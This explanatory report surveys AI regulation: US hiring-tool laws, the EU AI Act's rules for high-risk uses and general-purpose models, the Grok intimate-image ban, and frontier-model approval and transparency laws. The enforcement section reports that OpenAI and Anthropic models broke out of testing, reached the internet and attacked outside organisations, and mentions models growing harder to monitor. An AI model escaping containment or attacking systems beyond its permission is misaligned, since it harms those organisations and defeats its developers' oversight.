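HB 1709, the Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments, defined a decision as anything that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service, or the terms on which they got it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would include many small choices that lead up to the final decision.

They imagine a business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. The algorithm has therefore affected their access to a job, so the business might have to write an impact assessment for using social media. The same might be true if it used a language model to help draft the job description. The business in their example is small, and they say the bill exempted small businesses, but the example works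 just as well with a larger one.

The algorithm in the example can do real harm. In 2019 Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook, requesting the same audience for each. Facebook showed the lumber job ads to an audience that was 90% male and the supermarket cashier ads to one that was 85% female. The HB 1709 definition covered a genuine problem, but it would have made the employer write about an algorithm it could neither inspect nor change. Facebook was in a much better position to write about it.

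Colorado's new law avoids the problem by excluding advertising from its consequential decisions. This spares the employer a pointless document, but it means the law does not cover what Ali and colleagues found.

Texas dropped HB 1709 and instead enacted HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or for several other purposes, such as encouraging suicide. Under the act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent, so an impact ratio of 0.70 alone would not show that an employer broke the law. The act does not require private employers to write an assessment or tell applicants that they use AI.

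After a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, benefits, data, performance, limitations and monitoring. Colorado's 2024 impact assessment would have contained similar information, but a Texas company need not prepare it until the state asks. This saves a great deal of paperwork, but it also means that a company may deploy a system without ever considering these questions, and may break no rule in HB 149 if its tool turns out to be biased by accident.

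### Where general-purpose assistants fall

Each law treats a general-purpose assistant according to what the manager does with it.

| Law or bill | Manager asks an assistant to rank applicants | Manager asks it only to summarise applications | Duties on the assistant's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered if the ranking outweighs every other criterion | Probably not covered | None |
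| Colorado, from 2027 | Covered if the ranking affects who gets the job | Not covered | Only if it markets or supplies the assistant for such decisions |
| Texas HB 1709 (not enacted) | Covered, unless the employer was a small business | Possibly covered | Risk plans and impact assessments for covered uses |
| Texas HB 149 | Unlawful only if someone intends to discriminate or cause another listed harm | The same | The same ban |

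The difference between ranking and summarising is less clear in practice. If an assistant's summary leaves out an applicant's most relevant job, the manager may reject her without seeing a score.

Colorado also excludes assistants that answer people's questions, provided that no person has marketed, configured or intended the assistant for a consequential decision and that its acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in one. The policy requirement resembles the disclaimers on medical advice, since a developer can meet it by adding a sentence to a policy that few managers will read. But a manager who uses the assistant to rank applicants intends it for a consequential decision, so on the most natural reading the employer becomes responsible for a covered use, while the developer still owes the employer no documentation.

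The CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, wanted to exempt the employer as well. It asked the state to presume that general-purpose tools fall outside the law whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the tool's output. This would recreate New York's problem, because nearly every employer can say that a human makes the final decision.

The August draft would require a company that builds a hiring product on someone else's language model to get the legally required documents from the model's developer and pass them on to employers. But the developer does not have to write those documents if it never offered the model for use in hiring.

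New York's audit also assumes a tool that stays the same long enough to test and does one defined task, the kind that Wang and colleagues consider easier to evaluate. An auditor can run thousands of past applications through a screening product and calculate its impact ratios. But if ten managers each type their own instructions into an assistant and change them for each vacancy, it isn't clear what the auditor should test.

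### Whether better drafting would be enough

Weak enforcement explains part of New York's record, and the city could improve enforcement without changing the law. The Comptroller's audit suggests that officials missed problems they could have found. More staff, a working complaints line and random inspections would probably lead more employers to post bias audits.

Legislators could also make it harder for employers to excuse themselves. They could require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses a screening tool and how much weight it gives the output. Failing to declare would be a violation, and false statements would carry penalties. Legislators could also adopt Colorado's proposed presumption, or require employers to give reasons whenever they reject someone, as lenders do. Giving reasons could be a heavy burden for a vacancy with 5,000 applicants, so legislators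 might limit the duty to people who ask.

Many employers buy specialised hiring software from the same few suppliers. For this software, it is therefore not very convincing to object that the main difficulty with use-based regulation is the number of uses and how hard they are to see, which no drafting can change. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, who was suing the software company Workday for age discrimination, invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his case. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. By examining a handful of such suppliers, a regulator could learn about a very large number of decisions, and it could use their customer lists to check what employers declare.

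The reply is much stronger for general-purpose assistants. When a manager pastes applications into a chatbot on her own phone, there is no contract with a hiring supplier. The personnel department may honestly declare that the company uses no screening tool, and the applicants will get no notice. The developer may have the conversation in its logs, but neither New York City nor Colorado requires it to look for managers who are ranking applicants. An employer could reduce the problem by giving staff an approved assistant that keeps records and forbidding the use of others, but it would still rely on managers to obey.

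Weak enforcement and self-classification are therefore probably the better explanations of New York's results so far, since the law was written for purpose-built screening tools. There isn't enough evidence to determine how much each contributed, because no one has counted the employers that use such tools. A well-drafted and well-enforced version of the law could make a large difference for those tools, but it would miss more and more decisions as managers turn to general-purpose assistants.

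## The EU AI Act's two sets of rules

New York City and Colorado regulate the use of AI in hiring. The EU AI Act regulates this use and many others, but it also regulates general-purpose models whatever people use them for. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Act regulates systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one before the Act became law in 2024.

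A company can fall under both sets of rules. OpenAI, for example, supplies both a model and ChatGPT, which is a system. An employer that uses ChatGPT to choose staff supplies neither, but it may still have duties under the Act.

### Which uses are high-risk

The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, according to *AI Act*, an overview on the European Commission's website. The strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act leaves most other AI systems almost unregulated.

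A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. AI that keeps a lift or a surgical robot safe is high-risk if existing law requires an outside body to assess the product. The hospital's dosing assistant could also be high-risk on this basis if it counts as a medical device.

A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as education, credit, policing and border control. For employment, the list includes systems intended to filter job applications, evaluate candidates or target job advertisements. The EU therefore regulates the kind of advertising software that Colorado left out of its law.

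Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. As in medical device law, a supplier's own description of its product largely determines which rules apply. The provider of a high-risk system must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, but on the face of the text such misuse does not make a system high-risk.

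Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already finished
- look for patterns in past decisions, without replacing a person's judgement
- prepare material for an assessment that someone else will make

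The Commission's examples include classifying documents and reorganising information, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. Software could therefore be exempt if it only sorts applications by date, but not if it scores the applicants.

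The provider decides whether it qualifies for the exemption, much as New York employers decide whether they need a bias audit. But it must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, show that record to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they shortened the database entry but kept all three duties. Inspectors in Europe will have a list of the companies that claimed the exemption, which New York's inspectors lack, but it won't include companies that never considered whether the law applied to them.

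### What providers and deployers must do

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also keep logs and be suitably accurate. For most uses on the list, including hiring, the provider itself then certifies the system for its stated purpose, by checking its own work and declaring that the system complies.

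A deployer has fewer duties than a provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and watch for problems. It must also tell people when it uses a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they have to describe:

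- how they will use it, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it will affect, and what harm those people might suffer
- how staff will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

Deployers must send the results of the fundamental rights impact assessment to the national authority. The European Commission published a draft form for this on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

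The Article 27 assessment covers the system's purpose, the people affected and the safeguards, but it doesn't require evidence that the system works better than the alternatives. A city could complete the assessment for software that decides housing benefit claims without comparing the software with its own staff. European data protection law partly fills this gap by requiring organisations to assess whether risky processing of personal data is necessary and proportionate. A private employer that doesn't provide public services can skip the Article 27 assessment for its hiring tools, as can a hospital for a dosing assistant that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

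### Duties on models

The chapter on models applies before anyone has chosen a use for the model. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

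The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would just exceed the threshold:

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

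The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with similar capabilities. These exceptions partly address critics' doubts that training compute is a good measure of danger.

Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. They do not need the Commission to approve or certify a model before release.

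Some of these duties concern the company itself. The Commission's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, includes a commitment about who at the company manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. A property of the model triggers these duties, but the supervision extends to how the developer runs its business. Ball and Ramakrishnan had said this combination was possible.

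### A recruiter pastes in 200 CVs

Suppose a recruiter at a private company has 200 CVs for one vacancy. She pastes them into a general-purpose assistant and asks it to rank them. The company hasn't bought any hiring software, and the assistant's developer doesn't know what she is doing. This example assumes that the high-risk rules already apply, as they will from December 2027.

The Act lists evaluating job candidates as a high-risk use. The exemption doesn't apply, because ranking people by how well they would do a job is profiling. Asking the assistant only to put the CVs into the same format might have been exempt as a preparatory task. It is still unclear who counts as the provider and therefore has most of the duties.

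#### The developer as provider

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, the provider would often be the developer. Under paragraph 12, a company that presents its assistant as useful for almost anything, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, is deemed to intend those uses, particularly when the assistant is capable of them and the company could reasonably foresee them.

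A disclaimer alone does not keep an assistant out of the high-risk category. The company must also state the limits clearly and keep to them in all its material. If the terms of service forbid hiring decisions but an advertisement shows the assistant comparing candidates, the advertisement counts against the company. Colorado is more lenient, since a ban on such decisions in the acceptable use policy can help keep an assistant outside its law.

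Under this approach, an assistant sold for every purpose is a high-risk system as soon as it goes on sale, even if no one ever uses it for recruitment. The developer would have to manage the risks of ranking job candidates, marking exams, scoring borrowers and every other listed use it had not excluded.

#### The employer as provider

The other reading is based on Article 25. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. This last case expressly includes general-purpose systems. Arguably, the developer built a tool with no particular purpose and the recruiter gave it one, which would make her employer the provider of a hiring system.

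The two readings cannot both apply to the same request. Changing a system's purpose makes the employer a provider only if the system was not already high-risk. Under paragraph 12, an assistant sold for every purpose is already high-risk. Which reading applies therefore depends on how the developer has described its product.

| How the developer presents the assistant | Probable provider when the recruiter asks for a ranking |
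|---|---|
| Useful for any office task, with no exclusions | The developer |
| Hiring forbidden in the terms, but shown in advertisements | The developer |
| Hiring clearly excluded in all material | The employer, if her request counts as changing the purpose |

The last row is uncertain because typing a request may not be enough to change a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

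The Act's wording partly supports the developers. It defines purpose by what the provider intends, and the European Commission accepts that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside that purpose. Yet paragraph 12 of the guidelines uses foreseeability to decide what the purpose is. A court might think this stretches the definition, especially after the BioSemi ruling on medical devices, which depended on the manufacturer's intention. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

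But the definition also refers to sales material. A shop that advertises "everything for the garden" has told customers that it sells spades, even if it never mentions them. Similarly, a developer that promises help with any task at work has told recruiters that its model can help with theirs. The Commission's argument is strong when the advertising is this broad, and weaker when a company has merely failed to rule out a use.

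#### Who could test the ranking

The practical argument for making the developer responsible is stronger than the argument from the Act's text. As provider, the employer would have to document the design and training of a system whose inner workings it had never seen. Article 25 requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer that consistently excludes high-risk uses could therefore make the employer the provider and also withhold the documents the employer needs.

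The employer would also struggle to tell whether the assistant was biased. Suppose the 200 applicants are 120 men and 80 women, and the assistant's top 20 are 15 men and five women. The selection rates are 12.5% and 6.25%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.5, below the American warning level of 0.8. But if the assistant ignored sex and the groups were equally qualified, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time (chi-squared = 2.1). With 2,000 applicants and the same proportions, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 200,000 times. The developer can run thousands of test CVs through the assistant, but the recruiter has only 200.

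On the other hand, the developer doesn't know what the job involves or whether the recruiter reads more than the top ten. The Act deals with this by keeping the employer's duties as a deployer even when the developer is the provider. The employer would still have to oversee the ranking, retain the logs it controls and tell the candidates about the ranking. This division seems sensible. The main danger is that developers, faced with testing for the whole list, will make their assistants refuse to discuss CVs, even with applicants who want help improving their own.

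Enforcement would also be divided. After the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises an assistant if the same company or group built both the assistant and its underlying model, while a national authority supervises the employer. Neither will learn about the 200 CVs unless the recruiter discloses what she did, someone complains, or the developer checks its logs.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the guidelines by early December 2026, so paragraph 12 could still change. It missed its 2 February deadline for publishing them, as CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by a compliance software company, gives the end of the year as the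 expected date for the final version.

### Why the rules on uses are late

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, amended the Act to postpone the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay also covers deployers' duties, the fundamental rights assessment and Article 25. A recruiter who ranks candidates with an AI assistant today must obey discrimination and data protection law, but the high-risk rules do not yet apply to her or the developer.

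Legislators gave two main reasons. The technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems' compliance were all late. Companies would have had to follow the rules without knowing in detail what was expected, which legislators thought would make compliance far more expensive.

Standards turn general duties into requirements a company can check. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, but an engineer needs to know how to measure it. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission asked the two European standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on how providers manage quality, came out in October 2026, while the bodies were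 still working on the rest.

The delay is some evidence for the objection that regulating uses is hard to organise. The rules for uses needed standards that suited exam marking, credit scoring and border control, and 27 countries had to set up authorities. For models, the Commission needed one office to supervise a small number of companies. It had no official standards for models either, and as of October 2026 had not requested any. It relied on the code of practice instead. This suggests waiting for formal standards was partly a choice. An interim code for a few common uses, such as hiring, might have allowed some of the rules to start on time.

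Some systems will be exempt for even longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before a cut-off date may keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. So a supplier of hiring software has a reason to release a product early and then avoid improving it. The exemption will probably matter less for general-purpose assistants, because developers change them often.

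### Enforcing the rules on models

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to American companies, since the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

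The first major cases concern models that attacked other organisations while their developers were testing them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

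*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessment. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Act may not cover the lab incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this doubt in October, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but it does require providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks from those models' development, sale and use.

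The two provisions can be reconciled if the exemption covers only models that a company has never released. A developer would then have to control the risks of further tests on a model it already sells, but not of tests on an unreleased one. But this would exempt testing before release, when a developer knows least about what its model can do. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

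The high-risk rules would have helped little here even if they had started on time. No hospital or employer had deployed the models, so there was no deployer to justify the use.

The model rules have their own weakness in that the Commission relies heavily on what developers tell it. In November, the Future Society, other advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement and for the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about training compute and test results. The request is reasonable given New York's experience with its hiring law.

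### The ban on AI-made intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X, led to the ban. In late December 2025, users found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly, often where she and her followers could see it.

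The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Days later it said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the AI Act had no specific ban on such images.

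The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act came before the Grok scandal and did not include such a ban. The Council and the Parliament added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They referred to "nudification" apps and the widespread use of such systems in the explanatory part of the regulation, without naming Grok.

#### Why the ban covers suppliers

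The simplest law would have banned only the use. A person would break it by making the image, and the supplier of a general-purpose image tool would be no more responsible than the maker of a camera. The European Parliament and Council went further and banned supply in two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The system foreseeably and repeatably produces it, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

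A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. A company that uses an image generator with weak safeguards to design furniture catalogues does not break the ban, although the generator's supplier may have broken it.

Legislators said that these tools allow abuse on a large scale and that providers needed to know their obligations. There are also practical reasons to include suppliers. A victim may not know who made the image, and deleting it from one site doesn't remove the copies. Police would have to find thousands of users one at a time, but X could change what Grok does for all of them at once. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, so without a duty on suppliers the ban would have missed many of the people responsible for the Grok images. For example, a teenager who makes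 a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home may be committing a crime under national law, but the Act's ban on use would not normally apply to him.

The result resembles the filter that Wang and colleagues proposed for image generators. The Grok scandal supports their case, because rules that dealt only with users failed to prevent it.

The second kind of ban on supply also avoids the argument about the recruiter's CVs. It applies even if the developer never intended anyone to make intimate images, because it is enough that this was foreseeable. The duty is manageable because it covers one kind of output, which the developer can test for and block without knowing much about the user. A ranking of job applicants, by contrast, may be useful and fair in one company and discriminatory in another.

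#### What the ban leaves open

The ban covers realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not images of partly dressed people if no intimate parts are visible. Many of the Grok images put women in bikinis without their consent, so a large share of the images that caused the scandal may still be lawful under the AI Act. Legislators narrowed the ban to limit its interference with free expression. A wider ban could have covered swimwear advertisements and clothes-fitting apps.

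Providers also have to work out which safeguards are adequate. Legislators mention removing images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the chance of misuse, including by people who try to get around them with simple tricks. A company with a strong filter will not automatically break the law when one image gets through. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so courts will probably have to decide what "adequate" means.

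A developer can repair a failed filter on its own computers, but anyone who downloads a published model can remove the filter. The regulation takes account of how a provider releases its system and does not require safeguards to withstand significant technical modification. This is fair to developers who took reasonable care, but the most determined abusers can still make the images with downloaded models, and the remaining protection against them is the criminal law.

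## Laws and proposals aimed at frontier models and their developers

The EU AI Act requires developers to assess the risks of their most capable models but lets them release those models without prior approval. Several researchers have asked whether frontier developers should need approval before release, as drug companies need FDA approval before selling a new drug. American states have so far chosen weaker rules, though bills now before Congress would let the federal government block a model's release.

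### Approving models as the FDA approves drugs

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes two approvals, one for the model and another for its riskiest uses. The institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts and compared general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers. It found that the models are at least as complex as these devices, more novel and potentially as dangerous.

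Under this proposal, a developer would notify a regulator before starting a large training run, and would document the model and its data. It could release the model only after an outside audit and the regulator's approval. In high-risk fields, the agency already in charge would then review the finished application. The hospital's dosing assistant would therefore need the FDA's approval even though another regulator had already approved the model inside it.

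This would be expensive. The institute wants an AI regulator to have at least as much money as regulators in other safety-critical industries, such as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has an income of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. Developers could pay part of the cost. The institute also concedes that the FDA judges products in narrow settings, so the FDA's methods may miss a general-purpose model's unexpected capabilities.

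The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* takes that concession further. It summarises a discussion among former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others, who did not agree on everything. They thought the FDA's approach fits applications best, because evaluators can check whether an application is safe and works. For a base model, on which other companies build their applications, they saw "potentially intractable challenges", such as listing all the possible harms in advance. They suggested that financial regulation, which tries to stop one bank's failure from spreading to others, might be a better guide. They still wanted developers to document base models, because whoever reviews an application needs that information.

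The same experts complained that AI policymakers concentrate on harm and rarely ask for evidence of benefit. The FDA can approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because it knows how much patients stand to benefit. A regulator that reviewed a general-purpose model would have to weigh the risk of a biological attack against the combined value of bedtime stories, legal research and working software. It could still forbid a model that was obviously too dangerous, but it would have no principled way to decide how much risk was acceptable.

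#### What approval needs in order to work

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist, defines approval regulation, the FDA's method, as a combination of compulsory experiments and a veto. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Requiring only a fee or a form before a company can enter a market, as many governments do, is not approval regulation because it produces no evidence about the product.

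The method works for drugs partly because the regulator can identify three things:

- the product, which is usually a molecule
- the company responsible for it, and the places where it develops and makes the product
- the injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and how likely they are

Frontier models meet the second condition fairly well for now, because few companies can afford to train them. Carpenter warns that approval would become much harder if many developers could produce powerful models without the regulator's knowledge. The first condition is already a problem. Anthropic sells Fable and Mythos as separate products based on the same model, and its customers can add their own instructions and tools. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes created a new product that needed its own approval.

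The third condition fits worst. Carpenter uses the economists' term "Knightian uncertainty" for when nobody can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes. He also mentions the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst that has already happened. An AI regulator would have to imagine disasters that have never occurred, without anything like the decades of data on liver damage that a drug reviewer can consult.

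Carpenter is open to trying the method. He expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than rules in many other fields, so a government could adopt part of the method, learn from it and change course. He and Carson Ezell reached a similar conclusion in *An FDA for AI?* later in 2024.

Carpenter points out that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they behave well towards the regulator that will judge their next one. This incentive might work even better for AI, because frontier developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs. If a regulator could delay a developer's next model, the developer would have a strong reason to cooperate over the current one.

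#### A trial that a general-purpose model could pass

A drug trial tests a specific claim, such as that a tablet lowers blood pressure more than a placebo in adults with high blood pressure. The claim that a model is "safe and effective" doesn't specify a task, a user or an alternative for comparison, so no trial can test it. Even if a developer ran trials of a thousand separate tasks, a customer might use the model for one that wasn't tested.

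A developer could test a narrow claim about one danger, such as that the model does not help untrained people with a particular step in making a weapon. Researchers would give half the volunteers the model and the other half only a search engine, then compare how well they did on a harmless substitute for the real task. If the group with the model did better, that would be evidence against the claim.

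Even this trial might have to be large. If 5% of the volunteers with a search engine succeed and the model doubles that to 10%, a trial with 100 people in each group would miss the difference nearly three times out of four. To detect it four times out of five, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, each possibly doing days of laboratory work. They would also have to repeat the trial for the next model, and the harmless substitute might be easier or harder than the real task.

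A bad result on a test for one danger would be sufficient reason to stop a release, although a good result would cover only that danger. The Ada Lovelace Institute's two-part design is therefore better than a single approval, provided that regulators do not overstate what the first part covers. If a regulator called a model "approved" after checking that it did not help people make weapons, many buyers would assume that the regulator had also checked that it worked.

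### California's vetoed bill and the compute threshold

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to assess their own models before release. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

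CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting. He also thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The first objection is a version of premise 1, that the risk depends more on the use than on the model. The Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* similarly objects that laws of this type target the technology rather than specific misuse.

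The second objection concerned the compute threshold. Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Within one generation of models, those trained with more compute have also generally been more capable.

#### What o1-mini showed

On 12 September 2024, while the bill was on the governor's desk, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1-mini scored 70.0% on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, while o1-preview, a larger model released the same day, scored 44.6%. OpenAI charged 80% less for o1-mini, which was weaker than o1-preview on general knowledge. It didn't publish the training compute of either model, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold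 o1-mini was.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how a model can become more capable without approaching the threshold. Using the same rule of thumb as for the EU's threshold, a model with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs

6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24

operations, about one eightieth of California's figure. Once trained, the model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. An immediate answer of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10^13 operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes 2 × 10^15, or a hundred times as many. The extra work can make the answer much better, but the threshold counts only training.

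A threshold based on training compute also misses other improvements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys techniques such as giving a model tools or better prompts. Most of them improved performance on some test by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would do as well on that test as one at the threshold of 10^26.

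Supporters of compute thresholds can answer that a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. If the duties are light, including a harmless model matters little. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the compute figure from 2027, although models that cost less than $100 million would have remained exempt. The EU's rules allow for exceptions. The o1-mini case is therefore a strong argument against using one fixed number as the only trigger, but a much weaker one against using compute as a first filter.

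### What California, New York and Illinois require

After the veto, state legislators turned from liability to transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe California and New York as the first states to impose transparency duties on frontier developers. In mid-2026, Illinois passed a law based on the other two, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026).

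| Law | What triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train a model | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53, California (from January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework and risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers |
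| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Published safety framework, oversight by a new state office |
| SB 315, Illinois (passed in 2026) | Large frontier models, as the law defines them | Published safety framework, based on the other two laws |

The safety framework is the main document in all three laws enacted so far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around such frameworks, which bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also include. In California, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, what it will do if it finds one, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. The developer must then follow the framework. Center Forward (2026) lists the other main duties as publishing risk assessments and safety disclosures, and protecting employees who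 raise concerns.

SB 53 covers only very large harms. Its definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, includes "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected a million applicants would not meet that definition. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as a model giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

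California neither requires developers to get permission before releasing a model nor sets a safety standard that models must meet. It can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the promises in its published framework or misleading the public, so a developer with a vague framework is less exposed to fines than one with a precise framework. This resembles the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum recommend, but without inspectors to check whether a developer's plan is adequate. Publication lets outsiders compare companies' promises and lets employees point to a promise that their company is breaking.

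The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's and remove the ban. New York's law still has an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and higher maximum fines than California's, at $3 million for repeated violations.

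Both states combine a property of the model with a property of the company. This spares small firms that modify a large model, but revenue is an odd measure of danger. A start-up could raise $3 billion and train an enormous model before it had any customers. It would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but would escape the heavier duties, including the safety framework requirement. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on research spending, which would cover the start-up.

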